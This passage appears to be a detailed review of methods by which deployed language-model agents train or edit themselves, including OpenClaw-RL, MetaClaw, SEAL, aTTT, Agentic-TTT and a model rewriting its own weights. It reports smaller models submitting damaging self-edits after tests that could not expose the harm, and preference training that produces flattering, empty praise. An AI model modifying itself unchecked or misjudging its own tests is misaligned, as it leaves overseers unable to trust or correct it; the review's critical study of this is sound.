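where p(v) is the agent's probability for the token and p_T(v) is the teacher's with the hint. The factor q_v is the agent's probability again, rescaled so that the four candidates add up to one. For personal agents C is 1, so the −1.39 and +1.25 of the example become −1 and +1. Without the clip, a token that the teacher considers a thousand times less likely than the agent does would have a difference of −6.9 and could swamp everything else in the update.

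Wang and colleagues trained an agent without the clip, using an outcome reward that did not depend on length. The agent's answers kept getting longer, and by the end half of them reached the length limit. With the clip, a fifth still did.

### Grades from tool results

Most agent actions are followed by a tool's output rather than a user's reply. This gives the judge far more to grade, and the grade is often clear because a command either works or returns an error. But a command can work and still be the wrong one, and the judge's instructions are to grade a successful tool result as positive. If the agent in the example had changed the settings file with an editing tool, the tool would have reported success and the unchecked edit would have received +1. The user's complaint would have come one step later, after the agent's closing message that it had changed the port. As Wang and colleagues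 describe the system, the −1 and the hint would then both apply to that message instead of the edit. Their simulated users mostly avoid this problem because they ask to see the agent's text before it goes into a file and then complain about that text.

Tool results are a more reliable training signal when something also checks the final outcome. Wang and colleagues used the same software to train agents for terminals, graphical interfaces, programming and mathematics with tools. In two of these settings, they compared training on the final outcome alone with training that also used the average of the judge's votes on each step. Adding the votes raised the mathematics agent's score from 0.17 to 0.30, but the graphical-interface agent's score rose only from 0.31 to 0.33, and they measured it on the same tasks used for training. The agents made eight attempts at every task, in up to 128 environments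 at once, so the results support grading individual steps during ordinary training but not learning from a person's daily use.

### Simulated students and teachers

For the personal agent in the March version, a language model played a student who used OpenClaw for mathematics homework and didn't want to get caught using AI. The agent ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model with about 4 billion parameters. The model that played the student also scored how well the agent's first answer to each problem suited the student. Before training, the agent averaged 0.17.

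| Training signal | After 8 updates | After 16 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Grades only | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Hints only | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Grades alone barely helped, while hints alone worked well but took longer, because few replies contain a usable correction. Combining them produced most of the gain in the first eight updates, or 128 samples at 16 per update. One busy user might produce that many in a few days. This is the best argument for the method, though the result comes from one simulated user with one very consistent preference.

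In the printed examples, the agent at first gave the answer to a word problem in bold type. After training, it worked the sum out in a plain paragraph. For a simulated teacher who wanted friendly and specific comments on homework, one comment grew from just "Correct answer: 189 hours" to several paragraphs with emojis, which praised the student for converting days to hours "with such precision that the fractions canceled out neatly". The new comment is friendlier, but some of its detail is empty, and a score based on the user's preferences doesn't train the agent to leave it out.

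### Three users, one model or three

In the May revision, Wang and colleagues simulated a student, a teaching assistant who graded the student's homework, and a teacher who reviewed both. They counted the sessions before the agent's behaviour matched a user's preferences, so lower is better. They also compared their method with two memory systems that do not change the model's weights. Mem0 saves facts from past conversations and looks them up later, and Cognee stores them as a linked network.

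| | OpenClaw-RL | Mem0 | Cognee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three users share one model | 10.3 | 14.5 | 14.9 |
| Each user has a separate model | 15.0 | 15.1 | 15.1 |

The system can use shared weights or separate weights for each user, and its main result, 10.3 sessions, came from shared weights. With separate weights, training was no better than keeping notes, even though the system is meant to produce personal agents.

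Sharing probably helped because the model could learn from three people's reactions. If the lessons had carried over perfectly from one user to the next, each user would have needed about five sessions, a third of the roughly 15 needed if nothing had carried over. The actual figure is near the middle of that range, which suggests that a good part of what the model learned from one user was useful to the others.

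These three users were easy to serve together, though. The assistant wanted detail, the teacher wanted warmth and the student wanted clear steps, and these preferences don't conflict. Each user also opened with a different kind of request, so the model could infer from the text which style to use. A much harder test would be two teachers who send the same request, where one wants a single blunt sentence and the other wants a page of encouragement. A model with one set of weights would have to treat both the same way unless something in the context identified the user.

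Some details of the supporting tests are in doubt. Replacing the judge with a larger model, Qwen3-8B, changed the average only from 12.5 to 12.3 sessions, but the results for the smaller judge are identical to a row the paper gives elsewhere for a model with 32 billion weights. The student's instructions in the appendix also describe someone who wants to understand the homework, and they forbid asking for help to hide the use of AI, so it isn't clear which student produced the published numbers.

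### Where a personal model runs

OpenClaw runs on the user's computer, but the project's blog post, *OpenClaw-RL*, requires the model to run on the project's training server, which the user's computer reaches over the network. In the experiments, that server had eight GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. Four trained the agent's model, two ran it to generate responses, and two ran the judge.

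The same post calls the system private by design because the user hosts all of it. That is true for someone who owns such a server, but not for someone who chooses to train on Tinker, a commercial cloud service. Gen-Verse announced that option in its code repository, *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), three days after the paper. It also added adapter training that week, which makes a separate model for each user much smaller to store. The model is therefore "personal" in that it trains on the user's own conversations, but someone else may hold the weights or be able to read those conversations.

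### MetaClaw: rules at once, weights overnight

*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent learn at two speeds. MetaClaw sits between OpenClaw and the model, so it can add text to every request. When the agent fails, another language model reads the failed conversations and writes new "skills", which are short instructions with an example and a warning about the mistake. One skill tells the agent to make a backup copy before it changes any file. MetaClaw stores the skills in a library and adds them to the context when they seem relevant to a later task. The weights don't change, so a new skill takes effect with the next task.

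Training the weights is the slow part. A judge scores the agent's work, and a cloud service trains an adapter with GRPO once enough samples have accumulated. Xia and colleagues don't explain where the group of attempts for GRPO comes from in live use.

Loading the new weights pauses the agent for several minutes, according to aiming-lab's *MetaClaw* repository page (2026), so MetaClaw waits until the user is away. By default, it trains between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., or after 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity. It can also read the user's Google Calendar and train during meetings. If the user comes back early, it saves the unfinished work and continues the next time they are away.

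Users do not need a GPU because the judging and training run on other companies' machines. By default, the judge is OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and training runs on Tinker, so conversations can pass through two outside companies in addition to whichever one serves the model. Since April 2026, users have also been able to train on their own servers and give each agent its own adapter.

### Discarding scores from before a rule change

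MetaClaw learns both by writing skills and by updating the model's weights, and the two can interfere with each other. Suppose the agent overwrites a project file without a backup and scores zero. MetaClaw writes a skill that tells the agent to make a backup first, and from then on the agent does. If the failed attempt stayed in the training data, that night's update would adjust the weights to correct a mistake that the skill had already corrected. It would also train the model for a context without the skill, which the agent will no longer encounter.

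MetaClaw prevents this by labeling every attempt with the version number of the skill library in use. Failed attempts go to the skill writer. When it adds a skill, the version number goes up, and the trainer deletes everything it has collected under earlier versions. The trainer then updates the weights using only attempts made with the current skills in the context.

The deletion rule also discards useful data, since adding a skill about date formats deletes good examples of the agent moving files or drafting messages. A single user produces few examples, so a library that grows every day could keep the trainer from ever filling a batch. Xia and colleagues don't say how often this happened. Their description is also slightly inconsistent, because the formula for the weight update allows attempts from several earlier library versions, which the deletion rule would have removed.

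### What the weight updates added

Xia and colleagues built their own test, MetaClaw-Bench, which simulates an office worker's assistant over 44 workdays and 934 questions. Some questions are multiple choice. Others ask for a file, and a program checks whether it is entirely correct. In the second part of the test, the user has five unstated rules, such as a fixed format for times and a backup before every change. These take effect one by one between day 1 and day 10, and the agent has to work them out from feedback on its mistakes.

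The table shows percentage accuracy over all questions and the percentage of files that passed every check. Kimi K2.5 is the open-weight model that Cursor used as the base of Composer 2.

| Model | What MetaClaw changes | Part 1 accuracy | Part 1 files | Part 2 accuracy | Part 2 files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Nothing | 41.1 | 14.7 | 44.9 | 58.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | Skills | 44.0 | 17.1 | 49.1 | 67.5 |
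| Kimi K2.5 | Nothing | 21.4 | 2.0 | 21.1 | 18.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Skills | 28.3 | 2.0 | 26.9 | 33.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Skills and weights | 40.6 | 16.5 | 39.6 | 51.9 |

Written skills helped both models, but for Kimi the weight updates added more than the skills had. The difference is clearest in the files of part 1, where Kimi reached 2 per cent with skills alone and 16.5 per cent after training. For example, one task required adding an entry with four fields to a log. A skill gave Kimi the correct time format, but Kimi still left out one of the fields until it was trained.

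The daily results for part 2 support the same conclusion. Of the 11 file tasks each day, the trained agent passed about one on each of days 1 to 4, three or four on days 5 to 8, and all 11 on days 12 and 14, when every hidden rule was in force. Kimi's multiple-choice results in part 1 fell slightly as it got better at producing files, and training may have caused the drop.

Xia and colleagues stress that Kimi nearly caught up with GPT-5.2, scoring 40.6 per cent against 41.1. But Kimi had both skills and further training, while GPT-5.2 had neither. With skills but no further training, GPT-5.2 reached 44.0 per cent. So on this test, a weaker model trained after deployment did about as well as a stronger model used as released, and slightly worse than the stronger model with skills.

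Xia and colleagues did not test a version with weight updates but no skills, so it is unclear how much of the final gain depends on having both. They also mention a five-day training run without saying exactly which tasks supplied its data, so we can't tell how closely the training resembled the test. They concede that the test is an authored simulation and that gains of this size may not carry over to real work. In the last and hardest week of part 1, all five versions, including the full system, fell to similarly low scores.

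### Real users, but only in recordings

Neither group tested its system on people. The OpenClaw-RL blog post lists feedback from real users among its plans. Unlike simulated users, which always answer, never change their minds and complain only about what their instructions specify, real users may give up without a word or blame the agent for their own typing errors. The tests were also too short to show what a model is like after a year of nightly updates, or whether a preference learned in the first week can be unlearned in the tenth. OpenClaw-RL allowed at most 72 sessions per user by default, and MetaClaw's longest simulation covered 30 workdays.

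Other researchers have used real people's conversations, but mostly recorded ones. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained models on users' replies and long-term histories and found clear improvements for individual users. Its data was fixed in advance, and it lists as a next step a deployed model that keeps updating from its own conversations. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) applied a method close to OpenClaw-RL's hints to WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. The trained models followed instructions better on standard tests and didn't get worse at other things, which is encouraging given how messy real replies are. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) uses logs of real shopping sessions, where a purchase gives a firmer signal than most remarks do. The agent learns both from what the customer said and by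 learning to rank higher the product the customer eventually bought.

Like Cursor's old Tab records, these recordings contain no reactions to the newly trained model. If training made an assistant flattering, for example, the recordings couldn't show whether users would object. Nobody appears to have published a live test in which real people spend weeks using a model that changes separately for each user.

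## Models that produce their own updates: SEAL, direct weight edits and training during a task

At Cursor, and in OpenClaw-RL and MetaClaw, engineers decide what the model trains on and with which settings. Another line of research, starting with SEAL, gives part of that job to the model. In SEAL, a language model writes the material for its own fine-tuning. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT published the method in *Self-Adapting Language Models* in June 2025 and presented it at NeurIPS that year. They compare it to a student who turns a textbook chapter into notes before an exam instead of just rereading it.

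### SEAL: one passage through two loops

The model writes a self-edit, which can contain training text, settings for the training run, or both. An inner loop fine-tunes the model on a self-edit, and an outer loop trains the model to write self-edits that work better.

In an invented example, an encyclopedia passage describes a stone bridge that had five arches until a flood destroyed it in 1784, after which the town rebuilt it with three. The passage comes with about five questions, such as how many arches the bridge had in 1700, and their reference answers. SEAL gives the model the passage and prompts it to list the passage's implications. The model might write that the bridge lost two arches in the rebuilding, and that a traveller in 1700 would have seen five. The training program fine-tunes an adapter on the passage and the list, going over them ten times. The updated model then answers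 the questions without the passage in its context, and GPT-4.1 marks its answers against the reference answers.

For the outer loop, the model writes five different lists about the bridge. The program builds and tests an updated model from each list, three times over with different random seeds. Suppose the five lists average 0.4, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4. SEAL keeps the list that scored 0.8 and discards all the updated models. It does the same for 50 passages, then fine-tunes the original model to write lists like the 50 winners. If θ stands for the weights, C for the passage, SE for the self-edit and τ for the questions, the two loops are

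inner: θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)  
outer: change θ so that, given C, it writes self-edits with a higher average r(θ′, τ)

where SFT is ordinary fine-tuning on text and r is the score of the updated model. The outer loop isn't meant to teach the model about bridges. It teaches the model to write better notes. Zweiger and colleagues first tried GRPO here but found it unstable, so they settled for imitating the winners. The lists also have to be on-policy, because the value of a list depends on what the current weights already contain.

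A second experiment used ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The model chose training settings from a menu instead of writing text. It could turn on four kinds of extra training examples, which a program made by operations such as rotating, flipping or resizing the grids. It also chose the learning rate, the number of passes over the training data and whether the loss counted every token or only those in the answer.

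MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* describes a model that chooses both its data and how it learns from that data, which is accurate only for the puzzles. For the passages, the researchers fixed the training settings. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code that changes the system. SEAL limits self-edits to data and settings, which a fixed training procedure applies.

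### What SEAL gained and what it cost

The passages came from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia text, and the model was Qwen2.5-7B. The test had 974 questions about 200 passages that the outer loop had not used.

| What the model trained on before answering | Correct without the passage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own list, without the outer loop | 39.7% |
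| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own list, after the outer loop (SEAL) | 47.0% |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped. A list restates each fact in several forms, so it is more likely to include one that resembles the question. Two rounds of the outer loop added 7.3 points, which is the best evidence that a model can learn to prepare its own training data. Some of that gain may come from writing more, since the lists tended to get more detailed during training and a prompt that asked for longer lists also raised scores. But the outer loop still added a similar amount on top of that prompt.

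Zweiger and colleagues also stress that SEAL beat GPT-4.1, a much larger model, but its lead of 0.7 points is about seven questions out of 974, which is well within chance. In the June 2025 version of the paper, training on all 200 passages together gave 43.8 per cent with SEAL, 39.4 with GPT-4.1's lists and 41.0 with lists the model wrote before SEAL training. Zweiger and colleagues appear to have revised those figures since, so the larger lead is not safe to rely on. A blogger, in notes also titled *Self-Adapting Language Models*, judges that SEAL doesn't convincingly beat GPT-4.1's data, and reports that SEAL lost on single passages to Generative Adapter, a method in which a trained network turns a text directly into an adapter. A personal blog is a weak source, but the first judgement is consistent with the 0.7-point lead.

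The ARC result looks more dramatic, but the test had only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each. Llama-3.2-1B solved none of them from examples in its context. When it chose its own training settings without the outer loop, 20 per cent of its choices (8 of 40) led to a correct answer, and after the outer loop 72.5 per cent (29 of 40) did. Settings that people had chosen by hand reached 100 per cent, because the researchers had picked puzzles that this small model could solve with the right settings.

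With a model of 7 billion weights, SEAL takes 30 to 45 seconds to score one self-edit, because it has to fine-tune the model and then test it. Scoring with a test suite or a judge needs no training run. One round of SEAL's outer loop used 50 passages, five self-edits per passage and three seeds, for a total of 750 small training runs, and took about six hours on two high-end GPUs.

Zweiger and colleagues then updated the model on eight passages, one after another, and retested it on the earlier ones after each update. Its accuracy on those declined gradually but didn't collapse. The method included nothing to protect what the model already knew. They suggest lowering the reward for edits that damage earlier answers, which is one of several possible remedies for forgetting.

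### What keeps SEAL honest

SEAL's outside check is the set of questions and answers that people wrote for each passage. If a list gets the number of arches wrong, the updated model fails the question and the outer loop drops the list. This check exists only while the model is learning to write lists. Once deployed, the model writes a list about a new document and trains on that list without anyone checking the result. The reference answers also come from the passage, so the check rewards agreement with the passage even when the passage is wrong. If the encyclopedia has the wrong date for the flood, a perfect self-edit will store that date.

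This division suggests a possible compromise between a central model and separate ones. A developer with many marked questions could run the compute-intensive outer loop once, and each deployed copy would then need only the inner loop, which takes less compute, for its own documents. Most workplaces have documents but no marked questions about them. Zweiger and colleagues propose that the model write its own test questions while the document is still in its context. That would remove the need for people to write them, but a model that misreads the document would probably repeat the mistake in its answer key.

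### Why unchecked self-training drifts

A model that trains on its own output with no check at all still changes, even though it has learned nothing. Suppose an agent looking for a mug in a text game is equally likely to open the left or the right drawer. After each choice, an update moves the probability of that choice a fifth of the way towards 1, whether or not the drawer held the mug. If the agent happens to open the left drawer three times running, the probability goes

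0.5 → 0.6 → 0.68 → 0.744

Before each choice, the expected change is zero. At 0.6, for example, the agent has a 60 per cent chance of gaining 0.08 and a 40 per cent chance of losing 0.12, and these cancel. In general, if π is the model's policy and a is an action drawn from it,

E[ ∇ log π(a) ] = 0

This is the policy gradient that Cursor uses for Tab, but with the same reward for every action. Each update makes the agent more likely to repeat its latest choice, even though the update contains no information about which drawer is better. In this simplest form of drift, the agent becomes almost certain to choose one drawer if the updates continue, and chance determines which.

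Something from outside the model has to give the update a direction. It can be a score, as in SEAL, or new information in the text, such as what an agent found in a drawer.

### aTTT: training on a task while doing it

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *No Time Like the Present*, studied this problem in agents that update themselves during a task. (They work at the Chinese video company Kuaishou and are not the group behind OpenClaw-RL.) An agent often fails at long tasks that it is capable of completing. It returns to places it has already searched, repeats commands that failed and stops using earlier findings that are still in its context. In July 2026, the paper proposed a remedy called agentic test-time training (aTTT), which trains an adapter on the agent's own record of the task while the task is under way.

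After every five agent steps, the training program takes some text from the task. The text can be the agent's latest reasoning and action, the latest observation from the environment, or a short progress note that the base model writes. The program takes two gradient steps that make this text more probable, and the agent continues with the updated adapter. The update uses no reward and doesn't depend on whether the last action worked.

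When the agent makes progress, each text contains something new, such as a room it hasn't seen before, and the update helps keep that information available later. If it gets stuck, the texts repeat, and training on them makes the repeated action more likely, which produces more repetition to train on. In the researchers' records, repetition rose early and stayed high in failed tasks, while successful tasks kept producing new text.

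aTTT therefore gives repeated sequences of words less influence. For each token j in the new text, it looks at every three-token sequence that includes j and counts how often that sequence has appeared in the text of earlier updates. If f_j is the highest of these counts, the token's weight in the loss is

w_j = max(0.05, 1/(1 + f_j))

In this example, each word is one token, and the agent's earlier updates included "I open drawer one and find nothing" and "I open drawer two and find nothing". The new text is "I open drawer three and find a mug". The sequence "I open drawer" has appeared twice before, so those three words each get a weight of 1/3. No other three-word sequence is a repeat, so each word in "three and find a mug" keeps its full weight of 1. If the agent instead writes a sentence it has already trained on four times, every word gets a weight of 1/5. If it has already trained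 on the sentence 19 times, the weight reaches its minimum of 0.05.

A cruder filter would skip the whole update when too much of it is old, which in the example might discard the mug along with the drawer. The table shows success rates for Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld, a set of 140 household tasks in text form. The model solved 50.7 per cent with no training and 52.4 per cent with one update before the start.

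| | Agent's own text | Observations | Progress notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on everything | 53.1% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| Skip repetitive updates | 53.8% | 52.1% | 54.0% |
| aTTT | 55.7% | 55.5% | 54.3% |

The best gain, 5.0 points, is about seven tasks out of 140, averaged over three runs. It is roughly three times its standard error, so it is probably real, though it is also the best result from several combinations of models and texts. Training without a filter gave nearly the same results as not training. Dropping repetitive updates worked better than dropping the same number at random, which supports the idea that repetition causes the damage.

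On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, where agents fix real faults in software repositories, aTTT raised Qwen3.5-27B from 57.8 to 62.7 per cent and the 9B model from 35.6 to 38.4 per cent. The 27B model had gained nothing on the shorter household tasks, where it seldom got into loops. Qwen3.5-4B solved only 1.9 per cent of the household tasks without updates and at most 5.5 per cent with any of the updates, mainly because many of its commands were invalid. Wang, Hao and colleagues conclude that the method preserves abilities the agent already has and doesn't teach new ones, which fits these results.

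They also measured drift directly, using KL divergence to track how far an updated model's predictions had moved from the base model's. In failed tasks, the divergence rose above 2.0 with unfiltered training but stayed below 0.5 with aTTT. A standard setting that discourages a model from repeating recent words did not help and left the agent at 49.7 per cent, so the problem is in the agent's actions as well as its wording.

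With 16 tasks running at once, aTTT took 1.9 times as long as the same agents without training (28.3 minutes instead of 14.6 for the household tasks). This ratio compares elapsed time and doesn't include all the extra hardware, because separate GPUs calculated the updates while the agents kept working. Each task also needed its own adapter, and the system had to switch adapters while serving the agents.

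The weighting rule checks whether text is new, so a new mistake, such as a misread error message, gets full weight the first time it appears. The rule also misses mistakes repeated in different words, because it compares exact sequences. The outside information comes from the environment's replies, but the results depended on which text the program used. Observations worked best for the smallest model, the agent's own text for Qwen3.5-9B and progress notes for Gemma-3-12B. Wang, Hao and colleagues have no method for choosing among these types of text in advance.

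The system resets the adapter after every task. This is the most reliable protection, because in practice a bad update lasts an hour at most and can't affect anyone else. The reset also erases useful updates, so the coding agent would still have forgotten by Tuesday that its tests need a database.

### Agentic-TTT: deciding whether to update at all

Most of these methods help on some tasks and harm others, so an agent needs a way to choose. *Agentic-TTT* (Lu and Kankanhalli, October 2026) trains a model to make that choice. The system receives a stream of questions and has five update methods, including SEAL. For each question, the model can save material until there is enough to train on, run one of the methods, load an adapter from an earlier question, or answer. Every update produces a separate adapter and leaves the base model unchanged. The system stores each adapter in a library with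 a short description of its purpose.

The policy that makes these choices first learned from 177 example sequences and then by reinforcement learning. Apart from a small penalty for invalid actions, its reward was

R = (U − U₀) − λ(C − C₀)

where U is the score of the final answer and C the computing it took. U₀ and C₀ are the same quantities when the frozen model simply answers, and λ sets the price of computing. Suppose the frozen model would have got the question right. Then an update can't raise U above U₀, and the policy loses by the cost of the update. If the update turns the right answer into a wrong one, it loses a full point as well. The comparison with the frozen model is what teaches the policy to leave well alone.

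The test had 176 questions from eight fields, including mathematics, code, medicine and questions about passages. All the results below are for Qwen2.5-7B.

| | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Always update with SEAL | 0.248 |
| Answer without updating | 0.256 |
| Always update with TLM | 0.260 |
| Choose, with instructions but no training | 0.271 |
| Always update with TTRL | 0.335 |
| Choose by similarity to past questions | 0.347 |
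| Choose with the trained policy | 0.510 |
| Follow choices based on earlier tests of each method | 0.650 |

The trained policy nearly doubled the score. Over three training runs, it turned 141 wrong answers into right ones and only 7 right answers into wrong ones. It also reused its earlier adapters to answer 100 questions, which helped on 61 and hurt on one. Choosing matters because SEAL on its own raised accuracy on passages by 0.427 but cut it in mathematics by 0.368, and was slightly worse overall than no update.

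The doubling depends heavily on the choice of questions. Lu and Kankanhalli deliberately filled the test with questions that some update had already helped with, and they say the gains describe that selected set. In ordinary use, most questions may need no update, and the policy would then help far less and have more chances to do harm. The policy was also less reliable with other base models. A version for Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.105 in mathematics, and one for GLM-4-9B lost 0.200 on long documents, although both gained overall.

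Lu and Kankanhalli measure the computing used for updates in multiples of the amount needed to answer one question directly. With no penalty on computing, the total was 1,375.5. With the highest penalty they tried, it fell by 35.5 per cent to 886.9, and the share of questions that the model answered directly rose from 11.8 to 39.8 per cent. They don't specify in the main text whether the totals are for one question or a whole run. If they cover a whole run of 176 questions, updating with no penalty used about eight times as much computing as answering every question directly. Moderate penalties cut the total by about 30 per cent and slightly raised the average score, so some of the updates had been useless or harmful.

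As in SEAL, a program checked the answers against known solutions during training, but no one checks them in use, so the policy has to predict from the question whether an update will help. One of the methods it can choose, TTRL, has no outside answer even for its own training. It asks the model the same question many times and rewards the most common answer. This works if the model is usually right but inconsistent. If most of the attempts share a mistake, TTRL reinforces it. Zweiger and colleagues make the same objection to methods of this type, which they say will always be limited by the model's existing ability to evaluate answers. The operator can delete a bad adapter, but the policy can keep loading it until someone notices the problem.

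### A model that edits its weights without training

In all the methods so far, the model influences the update, but gradient training carries it out. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) removed the gradient training. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights through a Python program in which gradients were switched off. The model could write code to read and replace weights, and could run itself on practice problems or inspect its internal calculations up to 20 times in total.

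In one session the model began with a report on its own failures. On 80.5 per cent of mathematics problems it ran into a limit of 4,096 tokens before finishing, but 96 per cent of the answers it did finish were correct. It concluded that it reasoned well and had trouble stopping. It then compared its hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer, in answers that finished and answers that didn't. The average difference between the two gave a direction u. The model reduced what certain matrices W contribute along that direction:

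W′ = W − 0.05 u uᵀW

Here uᵀW gives the part of the matrix's output that lies along u, and the edit removes five per cent of it. If the matrix used to add 2.0 in that direction, it now adds 1.9. The output at right angles to u stays the same.

The first attempts, in a late layer, made the model worse. In one test, the edit gained one correct answer and lost six. The model then tried a small edit in layer 8. It kept this edit because it gained 24 correct answers and lost 11 over three tests. On 490 new problems with eight answers each, accuracy rose from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent, a real but very small gain.

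### Eight sessions with a check before submission

The larger gains came after Fan and colleagues added a stricter check. In a second series, the surrounding program tested each finished edit once on practice problems that the model could neither see nor use, and the model then submitted or withdrew the edit. In the first eight sessions, it withdrew five edits and submitted three. Two of the submitted edits, from sessions 2 and 8, clearly improved accuracy on the 490 problems, by 4.0 and 6.6 points. Each result had less than a one in 100,000 chance of arising from luck, so having eight tries doesn't explain them.

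The edit behind the 6.6 points was simpler than the layer-8 edit. About three-quarters of the layers in this model family keep a running memory of the text that fades as new tokens arrive. In each of these layers, the model added 0.5 to a number that controls the fading, which in this design should make the memory fade faster. After the edit, fewer answers ran out of tokens. In one example, the unedited model had repeated the same sentence 549 times without answering.

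So the model became better at finishing within a limit of 16,384 tokens, not at mathematics in the usual sense, though a user who had been waiting for those answers would still count that as an improvement. The claim that accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions needs more care, because each session started again from the original weights and the edits didn't build on one another. Three separate edits submitted in random order would show rising accuracy one time in six.

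Tests for damage were narrower than tests for improvement. During a session, the model counted the right answers that its edit turned wrong, and the 490 problems would have exposed a general loss of mathematical ability, but those problems came from the same pool as the practice problems. A faster-fading memory could plausibly make the model worse with long documents, which a mathematics test wouldn't reveal. Fan and colleagues did use six sets of image problems, but in a different experiment, in which the model repaired a copy of itself.

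For that experiment, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix in the copy with strong noise, which reduced its accuracy to zero, and told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupt. The model found a number 1,397 times larger than the typical one in that matrix and capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices. The copy recovered to 33.0 per cent on text problems, against 58.5 for the original, and to 83 per cent of the original's accuracy on images. The model had correctly identified the damaged matrix, and capping only that one would have brought the text score to 55.0. The 19 other edits were unwarranted and lowered the score by 22 points. Damage this extreme is also much easier to find than an ordinary flaw.

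Smaller models in the same family did badly. The 2B model made no edit. The 4B model added random noise to its weights, and its accuracy fell to zero in its own tests, but it kept adding failing edits and withdrew them only at the end. The 9B model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero. It had tested the edit only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests could not have revealed the loss. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to scale, and the 27B model did run better experiments. But the comparison uses very few sessions per model size, and the smaller models ran without the check on reserved problems, which would probably have caught the 9B model's edit.

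This method would partly suit separate models, because each of the most successful sessions took only a few hours on a single GPU and needed no training software. However, the small models, which people can most easily run themselves, broke. The outside check is again a set of problems with known answers, and the model makes the final decision. For real use, Fan and colleagues want a person to confirm every new version after it has been tested for safety as well as skill.

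Fan and colleagues' paper is dated 19 November 2026, so others have had little time to repeat the sessions. The closest support comes from a blog post published the same month by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues, whom Fan and colleagues credit with the nearest earlier work. Takehi's group had a frontier model trace a small model's loops to one direction in its hidden states and remove that direction from two layers. This makes the layer-8 edit more believable, but it doesn't replicate a model improving itself, because a much stronger model did the diagnosis.

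## Notes in the context or changes in the weights: tests on the same tasks

The main alternative to changing an agent's weights is to keep the model frozen and let it build up notes. This requires no training, the agent can use the notes on its next task, and a person can delete a bad line. Self-fine-tuning is worth the extra work only if it gives better results than keeping notes.

### What a frozen model gains from its own history

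*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much frontier models gain from earlier work. It gives agents series of related problems in six fields: software repairs, databases, radio signals, disease studies, sales forecasts and poker. In the database series, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews in a database with cryptic labels, such as "vrf" for verified purchases. It can run up to 15 queries before each answer. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, and a wrong answer scores 0. An agent that remembers what "vrf" means should need fewer queries on later questions.

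A strong model could score well here without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each system twice, once with its history and once starting afresh on every problem, and calculated

gain = (reward with history − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

Suppose an agent averages six queries and a reward of 0.6 without its history, and three queries and a reward of 0.8 with it. Its gain is 0.2 out of a possible 0.4, or 50 per cent. The table shows average gains over the six fields for the two models tested with the most kinds of memory.

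| What the agent keeps | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Its whole history | 20.1% | 25.4% |
| History that a coding product compresses when it gets long | 14.6% | 23.9% |
| A notepad that the model rewrites | 7.8% | 18.2% |
| Facts that Mem0 extracts and looks up | 20.2% | not tested |
| A playbook of lessons (ACE) | 8.6% | not tested |

Plain history, the simplest method, leaves everything in the context. It did at least as well as the more elaborate methods and often cost less. A full run with GPT-5.4 cost $18.40 with plain history and $62.80 with ACE. Plain history beat the notepad and ACE, but Mem0 matched it in the paper and is slightly ahead on the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, with a gain of 22.4 per cent against 18.9 per cent for plain history. Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that plain history beats dedicated memory systems therefore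 does not hold for Mem0.

The best gain of 25.4 per cent is better than it sounds, because no system could reach 100 per cent. To do so in the database series, a system would have to answer every question correctly without a single query, including the first question about an unknown database. In the software repairs, it would have to fix every bug in one step.

The results behind the average also differed widely between fields. Sonnet's clearest gains came in sales forecasting and radio monitoring. Sonnet's history made almost no difference in the software series, which consisted of 19 real bug fixes from two repositories. This may support Amodei's point that a coding agent can read most of what it needs in the repository.

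Frozen models don't always improve with practice. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got no better at the game Earthborne Rangers over 30 playthroughs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored higher than models from a year earlier only because they started higher. By contrast, *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) reports that scores on 134 tasks rose steadily over 12 hours of work. Its fitted curve for Opus 4.8 rises from about 30 points after one hour to 51 after 12. Part of this increase comes from having more time to work rather than from learning.

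### Corrections stored as rules

Plain history works less well when the useful lesson is one sentence in a long conversation. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) had agents turn each conversation into a short rule. The researchers tested them on the banking part of τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers. The agent can search about 700 policy documents, and a program checks whether it left the bank's database in the right state.

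Each agent attempted all 97 tasks four times. After every conversation, it was told whether it had succeeded and wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that", which it could look up later. In one version of the test, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The table shows pass^1, the share of all conversations that succeeded.

| | No memory | Rules from success or failure | Rules from corrections |
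|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.064 | 0.103 | 0.170 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.248 | not tested | 0.397 |

These averages include the first pass, when the agent had no rule for the task it faced. Sonnet succeeded on 26 of the 97 tasks on the first pass and 48 on the fourth. Sonnet, the stronger model, therefore gained more in absolute terms, which is evidence against the idea that notes only compensate for a weak model. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral had never solved without memory, it solved 22 at least once with corrections and five with verdicts alone.

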